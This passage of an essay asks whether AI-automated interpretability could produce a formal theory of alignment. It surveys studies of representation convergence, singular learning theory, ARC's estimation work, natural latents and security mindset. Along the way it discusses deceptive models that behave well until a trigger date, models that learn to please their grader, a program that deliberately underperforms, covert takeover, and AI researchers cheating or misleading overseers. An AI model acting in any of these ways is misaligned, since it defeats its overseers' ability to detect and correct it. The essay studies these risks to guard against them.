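Two later studies argue that the Clock and the Pizza are much more alike than they seemed. McCracken and colleagues describe both as versions of one abstract algorithm, which approximates the Chinese remainder theorem, a way to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the only candidate in every set. They predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and confirmed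 this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler designs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. In the first layer, networks with ordinary attention and networks with fixed attention arranged the pairs of numbers in almost the same way, in the flat disc typical of the Pizza. The researchers also found this disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally, so it no longer counts against universality.

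This restores universality only partly. Another design, which receives the two numbers side by side, produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it in the same family, because a suitable projection flattens the doughnut into the disc. This grouping is mathematically sound, but a more abstract description fits more networks partly because it predicts less about each one. Zhong and colleagues had also measured how far each network's outputs depended on the distance between the numbers, on a scale where 0 means entirely and 1 means not at all. Their main Pizza network scored 0.17 and their main Clock network 0.85. To predict which sums a network was likely to get wrong, a researcher would still have to examine that network.

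The comparison may also have corrected the explanation of the original network. Nanda and colleagues had good evidence about the frequencies and the final scores, but they modelled the neurons as multiplying together waves for the two numbers. McCracken and colleagues found that simple sums of such waves fit first-layer neurons better. If this also holds for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, an important step in one of the field's most complete explanations was wrong, and researchers found the error only by comparing that network with others.

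### Differences that come from the tool

In larger models, researchers often compare features found by sparse autoencoders, but these features change from one autoencoder training run to the next. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. The target model is the same in both runs, so the differences must come from the autoencoders.

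Two autoencoders can find different features in the same model because its activity can usually be split up in more than one way. Suppose that the activity at some point is the pair of numbers (1, 1). One autoencoder might describe it as two active features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another might use a single feature, (1, 1). Both descriptions reproduce the activity perfectly. If the true features are nearly at right angles to one another, a method can provably recover them, but the features of a large language model probably overlap too much for that. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating an autoencoder's features as one valid description among several.

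Common features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, as do broad clusters of related features. Rare and context-specific features vary most. This complicates safety work, because a feature linked to a rarely used hidden aim would probably be rare.

Anyone comparing two models therefore needs a baseline. Suppose that autoencoders for two different models share 40% of their features, but two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 45%. Most of the mismatch then comes from the tool, and the models could be nearly identical, so the 40% figure is not strong evidence against universality. One way to avoid this problem is to train a single tool, called a crosscoder, on both models at once, so that it describes them with a common set of features. Causal tests on each model can then check whether a shared feature has the same effect in both.

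### Whether large models converge

Another approach is to compare which things two models treat as similar, without looking at individual features. Huh and colleagues used it to argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their design or the kind of data they learn from. They argue mainly that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn to do more have fewer ways to differ.

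To compare an image model with a language model, researchers take $n$ captioned pictures, giving the pictures to one model and the captions to the other. For each item $i$, they list the $k$ items that each model represents most similarly to it, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and measure how much the lists overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)\big|$$

A score of 1 means the models always agree on the nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with image models. Among 78 image models, those that could do more tasks were more like one another.

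Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a stricter measure, compares the similarities between all items, not just nearest neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can get high scores by chance. A model that uses more numbers per item is more likely to look similar to another by accident. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with more layers.

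To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions and recomputed the score many times. They then rescaled the real score $s$ to

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeds. If $s$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.5, for example, the corrected score is only 0.2. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

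Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Huh and colleagues had compared image and language models on only 1,024 items. In a set that small, a photo of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because there are few other cars. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour in the image model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be the same make of car from any angle. For one pair of models, overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, so the models do share broad categories.

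The ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the larger test is more demanding. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute at least part of the fall in scores to this. But Koepke and colleagues report that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their scores as the collection grew. The fine detail that image and language models fail to share is therefore real structure.

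Shi and colleagues also think that the correction for chance can remove too much. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from each model's features separately, without comparing models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, corrected CKA still tended to rise with size. They therefore consider it an open question whether models converge on overall structure.

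Their broader explanation for the conflicting results is that each study tests a different kind of agreement. Two models can agree on nearest neighbours and disagree on distances, so both sides can be right about the same pair. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly separates relationships from distances. It also reports global agreement, based on the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by image and language models joined nearest neighbours, so this measure adds little to the evidence from nearest neighbours.

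As of late 2026, there is good evidence that capable models share broad categories and many neighbour relationships, but no settled evidence that they share more. Similar representations wouldn't guarantee similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and finds that they are similar mainly in how they process inputs. The similarity is strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. Models with random weights were more alike (a CKA of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity comes from shared design rather than from learning about the world.

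### Minds of other kinds

Most of the evidence from beyond artificial networks comes from vision. Huh and colleagues point out that image models and animal visual systems both have detectors for edges at particular angles, and that the models' representations partly match activity in the brain. A plausible reason is that both have to extract structure from the same kinds of scene. Koepke and colleagues draw on an opposing tradition in biology, which holds that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world of heat gradients, for example, may barely overlap with a bat's world of echoes.

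Even perfect convergence among today's models would be weak evidence about minds in general, because these models have similar designs, learn by similar methods and train largely on material that people produced. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical point that agreement between models doesn't by itself establish that they have captured a single underlying reality. The self-rewritten AI that the LessWrong author fears would lack much of what today's models have in common. The author's pessimism is therefore reasonable for minds in general, but it is much too strong for models built in similar ways, since someone who had fully explained one transformer would know to look for induction heads in the next.

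### Comparing models on purpose

One thoroughly explained model gives researchers methods and hypotheses to try on others. The Clock algorithm gave Zhong and colleagues precise predictions to check, and the ones that failed led them to a new algorithm, the Pizza.

Simple statistics show how little one case can establish about how common a mechanism is. If researchers find a mechanism in all of $n$ randomly chosen networks, they can be 95% confident that the share of networks without it is below

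$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For one network this limit is 95%, which is almost no information. For 20 networks it is 14%, and for 300 it is 1%.

Analyzing 300 networks by hand would be impractical, but AI agents could make it feasible. They are already fairly good at the engineering, and the task suits them because each comparison repeats a procedure that people can check once. A team could first retrain the same design from different random starting weights, then vary the training data, and then vary the design. Before each step, the agents would write down what the existing explanation predicts for the new networks, including which interventions should break them. People would examine the failed predictions first, since these show where the explanation stops applying.

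The formula holds only for the population the networks come from. Three hundred retrained copies of one design would support a confident claim about that design but almost none about others. Nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of minds in general, so no amount of labour would produce a figure like 1% for them. Researchers would instead need an argument for why any system that does a certain job must work in a certain way.

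## Whether the findings could become a formal theory of alignment

An argument that every system doing a certain job must work in a certain way would be part of a theory of minds. A theory of alignment would also have to explain what a system's aims are and how training produces them.

### What the theory would have to contain

Written as a single theorem, the result people hope for might look like this:

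$$\Pr\big[\,d(G(M),\,G^*) > \varepsilon\,\big] \le \delta$$

Here $M$ is a model produced by a training method, $G(M)$ is the model's goal, $G^*$ is the goal its developers intended, and $d$ measures the distance between the two goals. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the training method nearly always produces a model whose goal is close to the intended one.

Nobody can state this theorem precisely yet, because $G$, $G^*$ and $d$ have no agreed definitions. Defining $G$ means finding a rule that takes a real network and returns its goal. Researchers also need to define "agent" so they know what to apply the rule to. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model that share notes, the agent could be one copy or the whole group, and the group might pursue something that no single copy does. Defining $G^*$ means stating the developers' intended goal exactly enough to compare it with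 $G(M)$.

With the definitions in place, researchers would need laws that connect training to goals to prove the inequality for a particular training method. The inequality would also have to hold for models far more capable than any they have examined, because those are the models for which people would most need a guarantee.

### A complete explanation of a thermostat

A few sentences can fully explain how an old-fashioned thermostat works. The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. Below 19 degrees, the strip closes a switch and turns the heater on. Above 21 degrees, it opens the switch and turns the heater off.

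Whether the thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at about 20 degrees depends on what counts as a goal. It has that goal if a goal is any state towards which a system corrects its surroundings, but not if having a goal requires comparing plans. Examining the strip more closely won't help anyone choose between these definitions. If an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, the cooling comes on when the room gets cold and makes it colder. The strip works as before, but the thermostat no longer keeps the room at 20 degrees, so if it ever had that goal, the goal depended on the wiring outside it.

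The owner may only have wanted to stop the pipes from freezing during a holiday, in which case 20 degrees wastes money, but an engineer couldn't learn this by examining the thermostat's strip. Studying one thermostat also can't show how the factory's settings affect the switching temperature in general. If someone installs a heater ten times as powerful, the room may overshoot before the strip warms up. To predict that, an engineer needs to know about the room as well as the thermostat.

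### Whether a network's goal is written anywhere

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* doubts that a network contains any written goal. It compares a utility function (a score for how much a system "wants" each outcome) to a hat that an observer can put on basically anything.

There is a simple mathematical reason to take this seriously. Let $b$ be whatever a system actually does, and define

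$$U(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x = b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Any system's behaviour, even a falling stone's, perfectly maximises some utility function. A useful definition of "goal" therefore has to exclude most of the utility functions that fit a system's behaviour, and the behaviour alone doesn't determine which ones to exclude.

The commenter who raised the example of the bacterium thought systems that represent their goals internally were hugely different from "zombie-agentic" ones, which only act as if they had goals. Another commenter thought a process like evolution could easily produce something that seemed to be trying to make paperclips no matter what. They thought it would be much harder to produce something that robustly maximised paperclips, because repeating actions that worked in the past is easier than modelling the world well enough to choose the best of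 many plans. The author took the opposite view to the first commenter, that systems with explicit goals are the ones that need an almost godlike designer, while evolved systems such as people and GPT models are closer to zombies.

Suppose a model orders stock for a shop using thousands of learned rules of thumb. In an ordinary week, its orders fit "maximise profit", "keep the shelves full" and "please the manager" equally well. Someone who knew all the rules could work out what the model would order if the manager asked for something unprofitable, which would help to distinguish between the three descriptions. But if the model put profit first in some cases and the manager's wishes first in others, knowing all the rules still wouldn't be enough to identify its goal.

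Part of this dispute can be tested. If the model stores a goal, researchers should be able to change one thing inside it and redirect its orders, its emails to suppliers and its advice to staff all at once, much as replacing Texas with California changed an answer about capitals. If the same redirection takes thousands of unrelated edits, the author's view is closer to the truth. The result could well differ between models, and it could change as a model is trained.

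The commenter also asked whether a system's goal is what happens when it runs, or what is supposed to happen, even if it doesn't. No experiment answers that. A chess program that loses every game has winning as its goal only in the second sense. Most people who worry about alignment seem to mean something like the second, because they want to know what a model would do if it became better at achieving its goal.

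### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is the most direct attempt at a law linking training to its results. It concerns which of many possible solutions a learning system ends up with. In some solutions, the weights can change a good deal before the loss gets noticeably worse, while in others a tiny change ruins performance.

The theory's central object, the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, measures this. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. For small $\varepsilon$, leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

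$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Take a model with a single weight $w$ and its best setting at zero. If the loss is $w^2$, the weights with a loss below 0.0001 occupy a range 0.02 wide, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the range is 0.2 wide and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means that more settings will do, and in that sense the solution is simpler.

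The main result for alignment concerns a Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. Such a learner favours the solution with the lowest value of

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L$ is the average loss. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies this to models trained on human values. Because the formula charges for complexity as well as error, the learner can prefer a simple solution to a more accurate one, and a simple stand-in for a complicated set of values could be dangerous.

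Suppose one solution follows users' wishes, including the exceptions, and a simpler one does whatever earns approval. If the simpler one's loss is 0.01 higher and its coefficient is 20 lower, it is favored until there are about 19,800 examples, after which the accurate one is favored. But if the two behave the same on all the training data, their losses are equal and the simpler one is favored however much data of that kind the developers add. This expresses mathematically the worry that models learn to please their grader.

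The formula describes a Bayesian learner, though, and developers train by gradient descent, which takes small steps from one starting point and may never reach the solution the formula predicts. The coefficient is also a single number, and two solutions with the same $\lambda$ could have entirely different aims. Developers might therefore be able to use the theory to detect that a model had reorganised during training, but not to find out which aims it had learned.

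People who work on this theory have become more ambitious about what it should deliver. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that researchers from Timaeus, a start-up that works on singular learning theory, have joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form a non-profit called Sequent. The founders think the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone confidence before a superintelligent system is trained, and would ideally like a proof of safety first. UK AISI's research agenda also includes using learning theory to find early signs of failure and to prove impossibility results. An impossibility result could be very useful to developers because they would know not to wait for a guarantee that cannot be given.

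### Estimates calculated from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in the United States, focuses instead on mechanistic estimates. A program calculates these estimates of a network's behaviour from the weights, rather than running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), ARC's Jacob Hilton explains the reason for this approach with the example of a deceptive model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random testing before then would almost certainly miss the problem.

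A single neuron shows the difference between calculating an average and estimating it from samples. Suppose the neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Calculus gives its exact average output, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Averaging its output over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06, and making the error ten times smaller would take 100 times as many inputs.

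Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this idea to whole networks. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.) Their method follows the distribution of activity through the network:

1. It describes the inputs by their cumulants, which are the averages, the covariances, and further numbers that measure departures from a bell curve.
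2. At each layer, it calculates how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants.
3. It approximates the activation function, such as turning negative values into zero, by a series of polynomials, and updates the cumulants again.
4. At the last layer, it reads off the average output.

For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, the method provably reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while random sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof requires polynomial activation functions and a fairly small $\varepsilon$, but in experiments the method also worked with the standard activation function. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, which matter most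 for safety.

These networks had random weights and had not been trained. In 2026 ARC published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which one of its researchers explains how the method might be extended to trained models. A program would monitor training, detect structure as it forms, and pass that structure to the estimator as extra input. The estimator would then estimate the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, and training would lower this probability.

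The researcher's rule for such estimates is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose someone wants to estimate what share of the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 of them and find that 520 do. A pollster would estimate 52%. An estimator of ARC's kind starts from 50% and corrects only for the numbers it has checked, so it moves to about 50.000002%. If the true share were very different from 50%, there would have to be a reason, and ARC would want to find it and give it to the estimator. Under the same rule, if a model might be deceptive, its good behaviour in 1,000 tests is evidence only about those tests.

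The researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial case of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a set of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, as test cases. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo* summary, the largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. A 2025 critique, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, said that one part of the plan, deciding which aspects of a model to explain within a limited budget, is extremely hard. A later reply says that this step is probably unnecessary in the newer version of the plan.

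Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, distinguishes two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first, which he thinks is very likely right, is that everything a network does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so that if gradient descent can produce a model, it can also produce the explanation. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

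### Alignment without the word "trying"

A reader asked Christiano how an explanation of a chess program would reveal that the program had decided to play badly. Christiano replied that someone would estimate the program's chance of winning, and the estimate would be lower in games where it wasn't trying. The word "trying" would never appear in any output. Someone could likewise estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate would jump when a model began trying to take over.

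This is a good answer to the 2023 post. The post may be right that no goal is written in the network, but people could still use a full explanation to find and train away dangerous behaviour in that particular network. They wouldn't need to define $G$, because they would be asking about outcomes.

ARC would still need to define which outcomes are bad, which the ARC researcher calls the most neglected part of the agenda. The definition has to be a precise mathematical function that scores what a model does, even if it is too slow to use in practice. The obvious candidate is the user's later judgement, but then the function has to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good. Christiano's question about an investigation has a similar weakness, since a takeover that no investigator would notice wouldn't raise the estimate.

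A commenter on Christiano's post doubts that any fact about a model's internals could fill this gap. The commenter argues that alignment is a relation between a model, what people meant, and the circumstances. To judge whether an employee acted as a manager intended, someone needs to know why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether the employee could have asked, none of which is in the employee's head. The commenter accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance on narrower matters, such as whether a system looked at data it shouldn't have.

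Explanation is still useful despite this objection, just as the thermostat's owner still benefits from knowing how it works. But the objection means the definition of $G^*$ has to come from somewhere else, and Barez and colleagues agree that interpretability doesn't specify what a model should be aligned to.

### Natural latents

A theory that mentions human aims needs a way to connect a concept in a person's head with whatever plays the same role in a network. John Wentworth and David Lorell have worked on this with an idea called natural latents. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that explains what people do observe.

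Take a bent coin, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two long series of flips. The coin's bias $\Lambda$ has two special properties. Once someone knows the bias, the first series says nothing more about the second:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

Either series alone is also enough to estimate the bias, almost exactly if the series is long. A variable with both properties is a natural latent.

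The main result is that two observers who make the same predictions about the data can't have natural latents that differ in content. The proof is short in the exact case. Suppose Alice uses $\Lambda$ and Bob uses $\Lambda'$. Bob can work out $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, and gets the same answer either way. But once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. If two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary, so knowing $\Lambda$ fixes $\Lambda'$. Swapping Alice and Bob shows that $\Lambda'$ also fixes $\Lambda$, so they can translate between their latents even if they use different words or units.

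If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the theorem gives a condition under which a human concept must have a counterpart in the machine. It applies regardless of network design, as a general theory must. But nobody has shown that "what the user wants" is a natural latent of anything. Unlike a coin's bias, which affects every flip, a person's wishes may show up in only some of their actions. The theorem also assumes that the two observers make the same predictions about the same data, which a much more capable AI probably wouldn't, and it doesn't show where in a network to find the counterpart.

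The 2025 update of *The Plan*, their running account of this research, calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far. But the two had moved most of their effort to looking for the next foothold, and did not yet know what it would be.

### What AI has proved

In 2026, AI advanced most visibly in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of proofs from a single internal model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families, with three later withdrawn, and reports that they settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, and averaged about three hours of computing per solution.

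The release, which the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua says in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that a human mathematician would never have thought of using the tools Claude chose.

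The same month, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221* describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof and the statement of the theorem.

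The contributions to alignment theory are much smaller. Christiano says that ARC's researchers use AI extensively, and ARC was hiring someone to automate more of the work. ARC has also turned one of its theoretical problems into a competition, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, with at least $100,000 in prizes for better ways to estimate the output of random networks. The competition suits AI agents because a program can score every entry. But people had already decided what the score should measure, as with Chen and colleagues' benchmarks.

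People had also already stated all of the roughly 4,000 problems on OpenAI's list. Riemann stated his hypothesis in one sentence, and for more than a century mathematicians agreed on what it meant and argued only about how to prove it. Alignment researchers have no such statement to give an AI, because they haven't agreed on the definitions it would use.

Even in mathematics, people can misjudge what a proof shows. When OpenAI announced in October that its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the announcement didn't say what "existence" meant. A reader then persuaded him that OpenAI probably meant the definition used in a famous prize problem. People who want to know whether an AI is aligned have no such definition to refer to.

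### The case for optimism

Theories usually come after a lot of observation. Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's decades of measurements, and Newton later explained them. On the optimistic view, alignment has had no theory because it has had no measurements. Until recently, nobody could explain even one network well enough to compare its aims with its training.

AI agents could supply the measurements by training thousands of small networks in slightly different ways, explaining each one, and recording which training led to which internal organisation. They could then look for a law that fits all the cases, test it on new networks, and try to prove it. Something similar has already happened once, on a modest scale. Researchers had noticed that different networks develop similar representations. IAIFI, an AI and physics institute, reports that Liu Ziyin and Isaac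 Chuang of MIT proved that this similarity becomes perfect in certain simplified networks, and worked out when it breaks down.

The optimist can also answer the point about definitions. Mathematicians rarely get a definition right the first time. They propose one, prove things with it, find that it includes cases nobody had in mind, and repair it. An AI that can prove hundreds of hard theorems could go through this cycle very quickly. Given a proposed definition of "goal", it could search for things that meet the definition but clearly have no goals, such as a falling stone, or for an obvious schemer that doesn't meet it. People would only have to look at the counterexamples, which is much easier than thinking of them.

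The conceptual work may also be easier than it looks. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* suggests that the concepts alignment needs might be within human ability, and that people struggle mainly because they can keep only so much in mind at once. An AI that organised the arguments well and caught its own mistakes could help a great deal without exceptional intelligence.

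### The case for pessimism

The pessimist replies that Kepler could measure a planet's position without assuming any theory of gravity, but whether a network "wants" something depends on how wanting is defined. The thousands of measurements would therefore already assume the concept they were meant to reveal. If the agents recorded as a goal whatever feature best predicted a network's choices, they would find laws about such features. Those laws might be true but irrelevant to what a much more capable system would do with more freedom.

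Searching for counterexamples helps only when people can readily recognise one. Everyone agrees that a stone has no goals, but people disagree about whether a bacterium does, or a company, or a model that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings in the past. Most of the interesting cases for alignment are disputed in this way, and as Carlsmith points out, people have a poor record of judging such questions.

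Current models may also be worst at this kind of work. The essay on metacognition describes a 2025 study in which Kargupta and colleagues compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. As the problems became less structured, the models narrowed their range of strategies when they should have widened it. Those models are now old, and far stronger ones produced the mathematical results of 2026, but a precisely stated conjecture is about as structured as a problem can be. The essay warns that plausible errors, combined with a habit of agreeing with the user, could be more likely than scheming to lead to disaster. Christiano similarly expects that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" for some time.

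A formal theory could make such an error more convincing. Suppose an AI defines a model as honest if its answers match what a certain probe reads from its internal activity, and then proves, in a million checked lines, that some training method always produces honest models. If the probe measured the wrong thing, the result would be worthless even though the proof was flawless, and a busy executive would still come away thinking that honesty had been proved.

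The optimist has the better argument about laws. If a law says that one kind of training produces one kind of internal organisation, researchers can test its predictions without settling what a goal is. But explaining more networks won't show people what they ought to want from one, so the pessimist has the stronger case about $G^*$. Definitions of "agent" and "goal" are partly testable. A bad definition will often give bad predictions about how a model behaves in new situations, but researchers can notice this only in situations they can safely create.

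### A theory that didn't come from self-study

A theory of cognition could also come from mathematics, although the 2023 post assumes it would come from an AI's work on interpretability. The model that settled hundreds of open problems in October didn't need an explanation of its own weights to do so. The proof about natural latents doesn't mention networks, and ARC developed its estimates on random networks that have no thoughts to interpret.

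An AI that was forbidden to study itself could therefore still work on a general theory. This makes the author's ban less of an obstacle to research than it first appears, because the most valuable kind of result would still be possible, but it also makes the ban less protective. A good enough general theory of cognition would presumably explain how to build a better mind, so an AI that had worked one out could be dangerous without studying itself.

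Interpretability would still be needed to check whether a particular network met the assumptions of a theorem from pure mathematics. The finished weights alone might not be enough for this check. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, inspecting them afterwards would fail in the worst case, which is why the ARC researcher wants to watch structure form during training.

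### Existing, understood and applied

A theory of alignment could exist without anyone understanding it. Computers have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, but it has no version in ordinary language and no human can read it yet. Many mathematicians find this unsatisfying. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes a letter, signed by more than two dozen Fields medalists, warning that the AI companies' rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics.

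An unreadable proof might be good enough for safety. An engineer can rely on a checked theorem without following the proof, as long as they understand what the theorem says. ARC partly accepts this. It intends its explanations for an algorithm to use, and 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling* quotes ARC as saying that the goal is "not to have a human look at the structure".

An unreadable statement would be far worse than an unreadable proof. If the definition of the intended goal ran to thousands of AI-written pages, nobody would know what had been proved, however carefully a computer had checked it. A plain-language summary would help only if it matched the formal version, and even careful institutions can get that wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, does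 not correspond to the paper published with it. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the team that discovered this, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Mathematicians have time to resolve such a mismatch, but a developer who had already released a model on the strength of the summary would be in a worse position.

A theory can also exist and be well understood without applying to the system in question. Wu and colleagues' theorem is proved and understandable, but it covers no model that anyone uses. To apply a theory of alignment, a developer would have to show that a particular model met the theory's assumptions and still met them after every update, and would probably have to train the model differently from the start.

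In the post's scenario, the AGI rewrites itself and everybody dies unless a formal general theory "exists" by then, but the theory's existence would not be enough. If the developers had trained the AGI by ordinary methods years earlier, and a correct theory appeared only a month before the rewriting, they would learn how they should have built the AGI after they had already built it.

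## Making the decision with a security mindset

Developers have to decide how much interpretability research to delegate to AI long before anyone knows whether there will be a theory of alignment. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* appeals to security mindset for this decision. The appeal carries some weight, but how much depends on what security mindset requires.

### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

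The term "security mindset" comes from computer security. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, illustrates it with a children's ant farm that came without ants. The box held a card on which the customer wrote an address so that the company could mail some. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone a customer named. He argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail.

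One reader objected that good engineers think about failure too. Another replied that engineers mostly consider unintended causes of failure, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals consider someone looking for a weakness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a numerical example in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. Suppose $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. The probability that a random input is one of these is about $10^{-2300}$, so random testing would effectively never find one, even at a billion inputs a second. But someone who understands the program may be able to find one deliberately. Yudkowsky adds that the search matters more than whether an enemy conducts it, because any process that selects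 strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designer never imagined.

He then divides security mindset into an easier half and a harder one. The easier half, which he calls ordinary paranoia, means imagining attacks and blocking them. A programmer who worries about thieves reading a file of passwords might hide the file, encrypt it, and hide the key somewhere else. Using seven keys hidden in seven places would hardly help, because an attacker who can read the whole disk gets all of them. The harder half is to notice what the design assumes, in this case that nobody can read the file, and to remove that assumption. The computer can instead store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse, so a thief who copies the file still can't log in.

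Yudkowsky recommends writing down the factual assumptions behind a belief that a system is safe. For a password system, these might be that every password has at least 50 bits of randomness and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. They are more useful than "nobody can guess the password", which only restates the hope that the system is safe. Fifty bits allow about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ passwords, so a trillion guesses would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. More specific assumptions can support the trillion-guess limit. If the system allows one guess a second on each connection, and an attacker has at most 300,000 connections and gives up within a month, the total is about 780 billion guesses. Someone can check each of these numbers and might find that one is wrong.

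A laboratory that lists and blocks twenty ways an AI researcher might cheat still needs a reason to think there is no twenty-first. Finding that reason is harder than blocking the ways already listed. According to MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a careful person can look up the usual precautions for a simple, familiar system, but the harder skill becomes essential when the builders have to invent their own precautions. AI-led interpretability is new enough that its builders need that skill.

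### What the hopeful inference assumes

The hope that the LessWrong author rejects is roughly "the AI will understand cognition, so it will give us alignment". Written out, it needs at least five things to be true:

1. The AI can explain a capable model well enough to account for the behaviour that matters.
2. The explanation is correct, and people can tell that it is, even if the AI has a motive to mislead them.
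3. What the AI learns from one model also holds for the models people will need to control.
4. The findings lead to a theory of what a system's aims are and how to produce the intended ones.
5. Developers receive the theory and apply it before anyone uses the same knowledge to build something they can't control.

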